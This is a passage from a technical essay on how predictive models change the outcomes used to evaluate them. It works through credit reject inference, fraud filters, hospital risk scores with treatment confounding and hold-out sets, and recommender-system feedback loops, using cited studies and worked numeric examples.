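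The lender has to choose the 100 at random. If loan officers choose them, they will tend to pick the most promising, and the weights will be wrong. The lender also has to repeat the test from time to time, because new applicants and a different economy can change the result. Even a perfect test measures only how refused applicants do on the terms the lender offered them. More of them might have defaulted at a higher interest rate.

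### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to avoid this cost with statistical techniques called reject inference. These techniques assign probable outcomes to refused applicants (Kozodoi, 2019, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*). In one version, the lender trains a model on the loans it approved, uses that model to label some of the refused applicants as likely to repay or default, and trains again on both groups.

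These labels are guesses, and the lender may never collect the data to correct them. If the model in the example estimates that 60% of refused applicants would repay, the lender will record 1,200 good applicants instead of the true 1,600. A second round of training will probably reproduce the error because the new labels came from the first model.

For such guesses to be right without a test, applicants with the same recorded characteristics must be equally likely to repay whether or not the lender approved them, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions, called "missing at random" and "overlap", to obtain a single answer from selective data.

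The two conditions tend to exclude each other. If software refuses everyone below a fixed score, the lender knows why it refused each person, and the first condition holds. But nobody below the cutoff has a loan, so the lender has to assume that the pattern among higher-scoring applicants continues below it. If loan officers can overrule the software, some people below the cutoff do get loans. But the officers presumably had reasons, such as a convincing account of a new job, and those reasons may not be in the data. The approved applicants are then better risks than refused applicants whose records look the same. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding (2022)* warns that ignoring such hidden reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

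Human judgement does not guarantee overlap either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that experts find some cases so clear that they always decide them the same way. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, the bank has no outcomes to check whether those refusals are right.

More elaborate methods rely on different assumptions. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) lists Heckman's two-stage model among the established approaches. This model estimates the approval decision and default together, so it can allow for hidden factors that affect both. However, the lender has to assume how those factors are distributed, and the estimate is usually fragile unless some variable affects approval but not repayment. A lender can also buy credit-bureau data to see how refused applicants handled loans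 from other companies. These are real outcomes, but they cover only people whom another lender accepted, possibly on different terms, and some institutions may be unable to get the data.

The gains in practice seem small. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, developed a more careful form of reject inference and still concluded that the approach has "modest potential" to improve credit scores. They had more success correcting a model's evaluation for the missing applicants. Their results suggest that a lender who uses the corrected evaluation to decide how many people to approve could increase profit by about 8%. That is a good reason to use such methods, but they still depend on assumptions about the refused applicants. Even a small random test could show whether those assumptions are badly wrong.

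### Payment fraud

A fraud filter on card payments produces the same gap much faster. When a bank lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder usually disputes it and the bank learns of its mistake, but a blocked payment leaves the cardholder with no charge to dispute. A bank that watches only its fraud losses can improve that figure by blocking more payments, whether or not they are fraudulent.

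Many banks text a customer whose payment was blocked to ask whether it was genuine. A reply gives the bank an outcome, which a lender never gets for an applicant it rejects. But customers who pay with another card may not bother to reply, and a thief who controls the phone will say yes. The replies come from a self-selected group, so the bank can't weight them as it could weight cases chosen by lottery.

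A bank can instead let a random 5% of the blocked payments through. If it blocks 1,000 payments of 100 dollars and half are fraudulent, it would let through about 50 payments, with about 2,500 dollars of fraud among them. But unlike loan applicants, criminals can try again within seconds. If each payment has a 5% chance of being let through, someone who attempts 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The bank can prevent this by making the random choice once for each card instead of once for each payment. A stolen card that is selected would then work every time, so the bank also needs to cap the amount, which leaves large payments untested.

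## Hospital risk scores: when saving patients looks like error and harming them looks like accuracy

Unlike a lender, which never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a hospital usually learns what happened to the patients it scored. But its staff may have treated some of them differently because of the score, and the treatment may have changed the outcome.

A risk score estimates, from a patient's electronic record, the chance that the patient will suffer an event such as sepsis or an unplanned return to hospital. Some scores are calculated on a schedule. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it is high. Other scores are calculated when a clinician does something, such as ordering a test. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Stanford Health Care that supports both. The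 system sends the patient's data to a model, shows the result in the patient list or in a pop-up alert, and stores a copy. Later, another program looks up what happened to the patient and pairs the outcome with the stored score. The monitoring dashboard calculates accuracy from these pairs.

A doctor may give a patient fluids or book a follow-up visit between the risk score and the outcome. Researchers call such treatments confounding or interfering medical interventions. They are how performative prediction works in a hospital, and they can make a good model look bad or a harmful one look good.

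### When treatment works

Consider an invented hospital with 1,000 patients and an alert for those who are about to deteriorate.

| Group | Patients | Would deteriorate without the alert | Deteriorate with the alert in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 100 | 60 | 15 |
| No alert | 900 | 20 | 20 |

Staff treat the 100 patients with alerts and save 45 of the 60 who would have deteriorated. The alert's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts followed by deterioration, should be 60%, but the dashboard shows 15%. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorations preceded by an alert, should be 75% (60 of 80), but the dashboard shows 43% (15 of 35). A more effective treatment would lower both dashboard figures further.

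Someone who trusts the dashboard might switch the alert off, and 45 more patients in every 1,000 would deteriorate. Retraining on the new records can do the same damage more slowly. The retrained model would give these 100 patients a risk of 15%, which may be too low to trigger an alert. If they then went untreated, 60 of them would deteriorate. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart disease. Doctors prescribe statins to patients with high scores. A score retrained on those patients' records would underestimate the risk of similar people who are not yet taking statins.

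The size of the distortion depends on how often clinicians act on the score. In *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events*, a randomised trial of a model that predicts blood clots in hospitalised children, clinicians followed only 25.8% of the recommendations to start preventive treatment. At that rate, the invented alert would save about 12 patients instead of 45, and its measured PPV would be 48%. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, therefore advise hospitals to measure how consistently staff follow a model's recommendations. If staff follow most of the recommendations and the model's measured accuracy drops, the drop may be a sign that the model is helping patients.

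This makes real monitoring data hard to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two live models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicted readmission within 30 days, and the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions may have started to fall in the last of its four years. They write that this could mean that care had improved or that the model fit the data less well. They also note that the hospital may have missed patients who were readmitted elsewhere, which is a recording-rate problem.

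The other model predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. The number jumped in February 2021, and the monthly median from then on was 136. It rose because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, not because of treatment. In the original group, the median was still only 22. So a sudden fall in apparent accuracy is not good evidence of success either, unless somebody has checked for simpler explanations.

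### Correcting for the treatment

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the distortion in two ways at the University of Michigan. One simulation started from the records behind a published hospital model with an AUC of 0.86. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The researchers took untreated patients whom the model had flagged, simulated treatment for a share of them, and erased the event for a share of those treated.

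As both shares approached 100%, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. It fell below chance because treatment prevented events in patients with high scores, so most of the remaining events occurred in patients with lower scores. The 0.24 is an extreme case, since no hospital treats every flagged patient successfully.

The other simulation generated 1,000,000 patients and assigned each to one of 100 clinicians, who differed in how readily they used the alerts. Ansari and colleagues ran it 100 times, giving the alert more weight in the clinicians' decisions each time. They also compared four situations, ranging from a new treatment introduced with the model to an existing treatment that another new test also promotes. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured PPV about 65% below.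 These are relative reductions, so a true PPV of 60% would appear as 21%.

These figures depend on how well the simulated treatment works. With the settings that Ansari and colleagues report, it reduces the median patient's odds of the event by a factor of about 1,000. Few hospital treatments are nearly that effective, so the bias in a real hospital would probably be smaller for the same increase in treatment.

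Their correction adds back the events that the model prevented. Let $D$ be the event, $A$ an alert and $CE(M)$ the causal effect of the model, meaning the change in the overall event rate that its use brings about. Then

$$\text{PPV} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)} \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{P(D \text{ and no } A)}{P(D) - CE(M)}$$

In the invented hospital, the alert lowered the event rate from 8% to 3.5%, so $CE(M)$ is −0.045. One patient in ten got an alert. The corrected PPV is 0.15 + 0.045/0.1, or 60%, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.02/0.08, or 75%, both of which match the true values.

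The difficulty lies in finding $CE(M)$. A hospital could compare its current event rate with the rate before the model arrived, but that works only if nothing else changed, and in hospitals something nearly always does. Ansari and colleagues instead build the figure from the effect of the treatment:

$$CE(M) = CE(I \mid \text{treated after}) \times P(I_{\text{after}}) - CE(I \mid \text{treated before}) \times P(I_{\text{before}})$$

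Here $CE(I)$ is the average change in risk that the treatment causes in the patients who receive it, and $P(I)$ is the share of all patients who receive it. If nobody received the treatment before, the 100 flagged patients receive it now, and it lowers their risk by 45 percentage points on average, then $CE(M)$ is −0.45 × 0.1 = −0.045.

So the hospital needs a reliable estimate of those 45 points. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which makes treatments look less effective in hospital records than they are. If the analyst underestimates the effect at 35 points, the corrected PPV is 50% instead of 60%. If the error in the treatment effect is the same before and after deployment, the error in PPV equals that error times the number of extra treatments per alert. When intensive care is always full, for example, a model can change which patients get a bed but not how many do, so the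 error nearly cancels.

With the correction, the estimates stayed close to the true values in all four simulated situations. But the method assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts, which is false if a doctor reacts to a score just below the alert threshold. It also assumes that analysts have measured everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome, which no data can confirm. It handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient.

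Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model as another input can make things worse, though it seems simpler and other researchers have proposed it. Because sicker patients get more treatment, an ordinary prediction model may associate treatment with danger and raise the predicted risk of patients whom treatment has just made safer.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

In the examples so far, doctors gave extra treatment to patients at high risk. But doctors sometimes reserve a burdensome or scarce treatment for patients who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

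Their main example is a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

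Put invented numbers on this, with 1,000 patients in each group.

| Policy | Slow tumours: survive / die | Fast tumours: survive / die | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 700 / 300 | 500 / 500 | 800 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 700 / 300 | 300 / 700 | 1,000 | 0.70 |

Because the model has only two scores here, one for each group, its AUC equals one half plus half the difference between the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of the dead who did. Before deployment these shares were 58% and 37.5%, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards they were 70% and 30%, which gives 0.70. The new policy caused 200 more deaths, all among patients with a poor prognosis, so the model now separates survivors from the dead more cleanly.

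van Amsterdam and colleagues turn this into two definitions. Let $\pi_0$ be the old treatment policy and $\pi_f$ the new one, which treats a patient only if the model's prediction is above a threshold. A model with its threshold is self-fulfilling if

$$AUC(\pi_f) \ge AUC(\pi_0)$$

and it is harmful to a group of patients if their average outcome is worse under $\pi_f$ than it was under $\pi_0$. Neither property implies the other. The radiotherapy model has both.

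They then ask when a model will be self-fulfilling in a simplified setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Their Proposition 5 states that the model is always self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in every group, and never self-fulfilling if treatment makes it less likely in every group.

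Deploying the model changes only one group's treatment. Suppose the model predicts survival, the hospital treats only patients with a good prognosis, and treatment helps everyone. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the group with the poor prognosis loses its treatment and does worse. If it used to treat no one, the group with the good prognosis gains treatment and does better. Either way, the gap between the groups widens, so the AUC rises. If the model instead predicts heart attacks and the treatment prevents them, treating only the high-risk group narrows the gap under either earlier policy, and the AUC falls. This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a successful validation study offers no protection.

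### Reading harm from a change in AUC

In this simplified setting, an overseer who knows the old policy can work out from the change in AUC whether the model did harm.

| What the model predicts, and who gets treatment | Old policy | If AUC rose | If AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
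| A bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A rise in AUC indicates harm in two of the four rows and benefit in the other two. The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row, and the deterioration alert is close to the bottom row, where a successful model loses accuracy.

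Few hospitals could use the table directly, because they seldom treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it as a way to find out afterwards whether a hospital did harm by deploying a model without a proper trial, and they do not recommend it for new models. In their numerical experiments, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even with moderate treatment effects, including cases where treatment helped some patients and hurt others, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The experiments used invented populations, so they show that the problem can arise easily but not how often it does.

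A calibration check, by contrast, would reveal that something had changed. The radiotherapy model learned from the old records that half of the patients with fast tumours survive, but after deployment only 30% do. An overseer might conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it. The new model would predict 30% survival for fast tumours and 70% for slow ones, and it would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70. It would also be performatively stable, because as long as the centre withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, their survival rate will keep matching the prediction.

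Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same sequence in intensive care. In their hypothetical case, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance is at least 10%. The patient does not get it and dies. After several years of such refusals, the retrained model puts the chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO had improved in the meantime, the hospital could not learn this from its own records, because none of these patients had received it.

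van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about models that pass the calibration check both before and after deployment. For each group of patients, either the hospital did not change the treatment, or it changed a treatment that has no effect on the predicted outcome. In the radiotherapy example, survival among patients with fast tumours could stay at 50% after the change only if radiotherapy had never helped them live longer. They conclude that a model which stays well calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

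That conclusion is a little too strong. If radiotherapy did nothing for the survival of patients with fast tumours, stopping it would spare them the side effects, which was the centre's aim. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, but it still undermines a common reading of the dashboard. If a hospital bought a model to reduce deaths and the predicted death rates still match the observed ones in every group, the model has probably not reduced deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that guidance from American and European medicines regulators on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance. They would rather have hospitals track treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

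One way to avoid this problem is to build a model that predicts the patient's outcome under each available treatment, instead of a single risk. A doctor could then see that a patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 50% chance of survival with radiotherapy and a 30% chance without it. Building such a model requires either large randomised trials or records that let analysts account for every reason doctors chose one treatment over another. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the necessary data are often unavailable.

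### Charts that sound an alarm

Hospitals also need to notice when a model gets worse while it is in use. Feng and colleagues compared six ways to do this for a model that predicts a patient's risk of readmission within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment within five days. The clinician sees these predictions before deciding whether to book the appointment.

The raw figures are biased in both directions. Successful follow-up makes the observed PPV too low, as treatment did for the deterioration alert. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of "will not be readmitted" predictions that come true, is too high. Suppose the model predicts that 100 patients will be fine without follow-up, and 90 of them really would be. Clinicians book follow-up anyway for the 20 whose scores are closest to the cutoff, including 6 of the 10 patients for whom the model is wrong. Among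 the 80 who go home without an appointment, 76 are fine, so the observed NPV is 95% instead of 90%. (In Ansari and colleagues' method the NPV needs no correction, because they assume that clinicians react only to alerts.)

Feng and colleagues consider three criteria for when a model is still good enough:

1. The average PPV and NPV stay above limits that the hospital sets in advance.
2. They stay above such limits in each of several chosen subgroups.
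3. No predicted risk is more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance, for any kind of patient. With a tolerance of 2 points, patients with a predicted risk of 80% must have a true risk of at least 78%, and patients with a predicted risk of 20% must have a true risk of at most 22%.

The hospital can check each criterion with either of two data sources. It can observe what clinicians choose, or it can assign follow-up by a lottery with known odds. That makes six procedures, and all of them use a CUSUM chart, a tool from factory quality control that dates from 1954. For PPV, a simple version is

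$$C(t) = \max_{\tau \le t} \sum_{i=\tau}^{t} (c - h_i)$$

where $c$ is the lowest acceptable PPV and $h_i$ is 1 if alert number $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong. With $c = 0.6$, each wrong alert adds 0.6 and each right one subtracts 0.4. If the true PPV is 60%, the steps average zero. If it falls to 50%, the sum grows by 0.1 per alert on average until it crosses a control limit and sets off an alarm. Taking the maximum over all starting points $\tau$ means that years of good performance cannot hide a recent decline.

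The deterioration alert would set off this chart almost immediately. With an observed PPV of 15%, the sum would grow by 0.45 per alert even though the model performs as it should. Feng and colleagues avoid this with inverse-probability weighting, as for police patrols. They weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that patient received. If the hospital uses a lottery, it knows these probabilities. Otherwise, it has to estimate them in a preliminary phase, when clinicians already use the model but monitoring has not begun. As with the patrols, none of these probabilities can be zero. This condition is more likely to fail when the model is better, because clinicians then follow it nearly every time.

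Criterion 3 compares each prediction with the patient's outcome under the treatment they received, so it needs neither the weights nor a preliminary phase.

To see which procedure detects a drop in accuracy fastest, Feng and colleagues simulated a readmission model whose accuracy fell suddenly after 500 patients. They varied the size of the drop (10 or 20 points), the treatment it affected, and whether it affected everyone, a subgroup on the monitoring list, or a subgroup that did not match the list. Each chart had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

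The uncorrected chart detected decay fastest when the model got worse for everyone, but only because the PPV had already fallen as soon as clinicians began to use the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the procedures that corrected for treatment, those based on criterion 3 were consistently the best at detecting decay, especially when it was small or confined to a few patients. Lotteries sped up detection when the predictions went wrong for the treatment clinicians seldom chose, but slowed it when the predictions went wrong for the treatment clinicians usually chose. They made little difference to the procedures based on criterion 3.

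Feng and colleagues conclude that criterion 3 with ordinary observational data is a reasonable choice here, so the hospital would not have to randomise anyone. However, their simulated clinicians chose treatments based only on the model's output. A real doctor may book follow-up because a patient looks confused or lives alone. If the record does not mention this, the observational procedures can give wrong results, and the simulation did not test that case. An alarm under criterion 3 is also harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the model has got worse or that it was always wrong about some small group.

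### Withholding scores from some patients

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by hiding the score for a random group of patients, called a hold-out set. The software still calculates and stores their scores, but clinicians do not see them and treat these patients as they would have without the model. The hospital can use the group's outcomes to measure the model's accuracy under usual care, and can safely use them for retraining. It can also compare them with everyone else's outcomes to find out whether the model helps patients.

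Suppose a hospital hides 100 of its next 1,000 deterioration alerts from staff. About 60 of those patients deteriorate, so the hospital estimates that the PPV is 60%, give or take 10 points. Only 15 would have deteriorated if staff had seen the alerts, so the measurement leads to 45 preventable deteriorations. A hold-out set does more harm when the error it removes is larger. If the treatment saved only 5 patients in 100, hiding the alerts would lead to only 5 preventable deteriorations, but the dashboard would already show a PPV of 55%, so there would be little to correct.

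The group therefore has to be large enough to produce a good updated model for everybody, but small enough that too many patients don't go without a score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to find the best size and applies the method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The paper proves that the total harm can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$ in a population of size $N$. A population 1,000 times larger would then have about 100 times the total harm, or a tenth of the harm per person. The paper also argues that in general no alternative can match this.

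The ethical objection, which Chislett and colleagues set out in detail, is that doctors should use all the available information for the patient they are treating. Patients in the hold-out group give up a possible benefit for the sake of others, usually without consenting, and would reasonably expect a score if they knew that one existed. The usual defence of randomised trials is that doctors may randomise patients when they do not know which treatment is better. That defence does not fit well here, because if a score has been shown to help, doctors do know, and if it has not, it is unclear why they should use it at all.

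Chislett and colleagues reply that going without a hold-out group also harms people. As treatment and medical practice change the data, an updated score will underestimate the risk of the patients who most need help, and that harm spreads over the whole population. Patients without a score can still receive every treatment, and their doctors can still judge their risk. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model would be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. A hospital system could also hide the scores in whole clinics chosen at random. Every patient of a given doctor would then get the same care, but care would differ between clinics.

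These replies are persuasive for only some scores. Chislett and colleagues contrast the Epic Sepsis Model with SPARRA, a Scottish score that gives family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. They consider a hold-out group defensible for SPARRA, because a missing score is one small factor among many and any harm would be slow and probably minor. But sepsis can kill a hospital patient within hours, and Chislett and colleagues call withholding sepsis scores a gross violation of research ethics, even if patients agree, because they are in no condition to consent.

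Their argument depends on the score helping patients, which nobody has established for many scores. Chislett and colleagues accept that there may be real uncertainty when a hospital first introduces a model, so a hold-out group is easiest to justify then. It becomes harder to justify later because, as Ansari and colleagues point out, clinicians come to rely on the tool and its use becomes the standard of care.

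### Hospitals that have tried it

Most of the evidence about these distortions is simulated or theoretical. Feng and colleagues used computer-generated patients, as did Ansari and colleagues in their larger simulation, and the radiotherapy and ECMO cases are hypothetical. None of these studies compared a live model's accuracy between patients whose doctors saw the score and patients whose doctors did not. However, a few hospitals have withheld real patients' scores from doctors.

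*A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions* (Coombs, Orlando and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts which cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 60 days, so that staff can offer them hospital-level care at home. In early 2020, the Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah randomly assigned 1,236 patients to a hold-out group of 633 and a second group of 603. It passed the high-risk patients in the second group on to clinical staff for review. In the hold-out group, 22% of the patients with a high predicted risk went on to visit an emergency department, close to the 26% in earlier records.

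The hold-out group contained only 61 high-risk patients, so the true PPV could lie anywhere between 12% and 34%. The follow-up period also ran into the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the model's PPV was lower. Because Coombs and colleagues measured accuracy only in the hold-out group, the study does not show how wrong the dashboard would have been without a hold-out group. The university's ethics board classed the project as quality improvement rather than research on human subjects, and so required no ethical oversight.

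Stanford's system can randomly hide scores and reweight the results, but Corbin and colleagues demonstrated only a silent trial, in which no clinician saw any score. For five weeks in 2023, 12 models predicted laboratory test results in the background. Their AUCs were generally several points lower than on historical data, with sodium falling from 0.79 to 0.71. The predictions could not have influenced anyone's care, so feedback cannot explain the drop. The trial gave the hospital a pre-launch baseline unaffected by feedback, and the cloud computing cost less than 300 dollars. But a silent trial cannot measure the feedback that begins when the scores go live, because the trial ends at that point.

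Randomised trials of a model's effect on patients also withhold it from a control group. The trial on blood clots in children covered 17,427 hospital stays. Clots developed in 0.9% of stays with model-guided care and 0.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The control group therefore lost no measurable benefit, which supports the case for randomising at launch. The model had been accurate in validation, but clinicians were reluctant to follow it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reviews such studies, including a trial that switched on a septic shock alert at different sites in random order. Patients received early treatment in 39.0% of cases with the alert and 38.9% without it.

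Trials like these can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model or the patients may have changed by the time the results arrive. The review also describes a design that doesn't require hiding scores. A hospital that alerts staff above a fixed score can compare patients just above the cutoff with patients just below it, who are nearly the same except for the alert. In one study of a deterioration alert, the share of patients who needed an escalation of care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the cutoff than just below it. This method measures the alert's effect only near the cutoff. It can't show how patients with the highest scores would do without an alert, because they always get one.

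## Recommender systems: clicks that the ranking itself produced

Recommender systems decide which videos, songs, articles or products each user sees and in what order. They influence users more directly than a hospital's risk score influences patients, because the score affects patients only if a doctor acts on it. Users choose from what the system shows them, and their choices are the platform's main data for training and evaluating the system.

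Most recommenders calculate a score for each user and item, and show the user the items with the highest scores. In a common design, the system describes user $u$ by a list of numbers $\theta_u$ and item $i$ by another list $\beta_i$, and multiplies the two:

$$s_{ui} = \theta_u \cdot \beta_i$$

If one of the numbers stands for comedy, a user with a high value there gets high scores for funny films. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit past behaviour, such as clicks, purchases or minutes watched. The platform then retrains the system on newer behaviour, often every day.

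Before launching a recommender, engineers hide some past clicks from the new model and check whether it ranks the items users clicked near the top. After launch, they track the click rate (the share of displayed items that users click) and viewing time.

A recommender system influences the click figures used to monitor it because it chooses what users can click on, and because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. Over time it may also change what people want, since someone who hears a lot of jazz may come to like it.

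### A taste discovered or a taste created

Suppose a news app's 1,000 users click on 30% of the articles it shows them about topic A. After three months with a new recommender, they click on 50%.

Perhaps every user started at 30%, and the app showed them so many articles about topic A that their interest grew. Or perhaps nobody's interest changed. Half of the users may always have clicked on 50% of these articles and the other half on 10%, which averages 30%. The recommender may then have learned who was interested and stopped showing these articles to everybody else.

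The dashboard shows the same rise in both cases. An A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product, does not help if the company compares only click rates. Users who kept the old recommender would still have a 30% click rate and users of the new one 50%, whichever explanation is right.

To tell the two apart, the company has to finish the A/B test by showing both groups the same randomly chosen articles about topic A.

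| Click rate on topic A | Old recommender | New recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, in either case | 30% | 50% |
| Same test articles, if the taste was created | 30% | 50% |
| Same test articles, if the taste was discovered | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the new recommender's users click on only 30% of the test articles because those articles also go to the uninterested half. With 500 users in each group and one test article per user, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a 20-point gap would be easy to detect. The comparison is less reliable if users in the two groups influence each other, for example by sharing articles. It also does not show whether a new taste is good for the person who acquired it.

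### How far the order of results moves clicks

Platforms have often measured a recommender's influence by counting clicks on its recommendations. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) cites a 2016 finding that about 80% of the hours people streamed on Netflix came from recommendations, but some of those people would have found the same films anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might well have searched for a hat next, in which case the recommendation saved some typing but did not cause the visit to the hat's page.

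Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define influence as the change that a platform can cause. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that a platform could bring about by switching from its current algorithm $a_0$ to one of a given set of alternatives $\mathcal{A}$:

$$PP = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}\,\big|z_{a_0}(q) - z_a(q)\big|$$

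For a search engine, $\mathcal{Q}$ could be a set of searches, and $z_a(q)$ could be 1 if the user clicks on a particular result under algorithm $a$ and 0 otherwise. The definition takes the largest change over all the alternatives, so measuring the effect of any one gives a lower bound.

Researchers outside the company can measure such an effect without access to its algorithm. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that rearranged their search results. For every search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it picked an arrangement at random. It could leave the order alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

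Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on the top result was at least 0.27 for these users. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, a lower place combined with added boxes and advertisements reduced the result's clicks by 66%. This matters for competition law because the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in this way.

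The result in first place got the most clicks on average under every arrangement tested, so anyone monitoring clicks would have seen apparent confirmation of whichever of these rankings Google used. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe the rankings as close to performatively stable. The clicks still contained some information about quality, since Google's own top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

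The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. The experiment also measures only how order affects the clicks on a single search, and was not designed to detect a change in what people want.

### Grading a new recommender on old clicks

Position and selection also distort the tests that engineers run before launch. Suppose an old recommender shows article X to 900 randomly chosen users and article Y to 100. Users like the two equally and click on either one 20% of the time, so the log contains 180 clicks on X and 20 on Y. If engineers use this log to test two new models, one that always recommends X and one that always recommends Y, the first predicts 90% of the clicks and the second 10%, although users would be equally happy with either.

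The correction used for police patrols also works here if the platform knows how likely each article was to be shown. Dividing each article's clicks by that probability gives 180/0.9 = 200 and 20/0.1 = 200.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) warned in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that tests on data collected under one recommender favour models similar to it. For example, many researchers test new systems on data from MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on what similar users liked. New systems that work the same way will probably do well on these data, whether or not they are better. Chaney et al. ask platforms to at least log which recommender was running when they recorded each user's behaviour.

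Chaney and colleagues simulated a platform that keeps retraining on data its own recommender has influenced. In each round, each of 100 users picked one item based on its appeal and its place in the list. The simulation multiplied the appeal of an item at rank $n$ by $n^{-0.8}$, so the second item had to be 1.74 times as appealing as the first for a user to choose it. They compared four common types of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes.

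When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then drifted apart again. When they were retrained after every round, all four common types made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did, and users did not benefit from the extra similarity. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's. The simulation holds users' tastes fixed, so these effects come entirely from which items the recommenders showed them.

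More recent work suggests that the result depends on the model. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulates two more years of shopping, retraining seven recommenders every month and varying how often shoppers follow the recommendations. When shoppers followed them more often, each person's purchases became more evenly spread over different products, but with most of the recommenders, purchases across all shoppers became concentrated on fewer products.

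One model, LightGCN, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular products, and the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by as much as 110%. With NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven, the overlap fell by up to 33%. A company that tracks only the variety in each customer's purchases would see an improvement with either model. The simulated shoppers ignore prices and brands, and Barlacchi and colleagues say the results still need checking against real behaviour over time.

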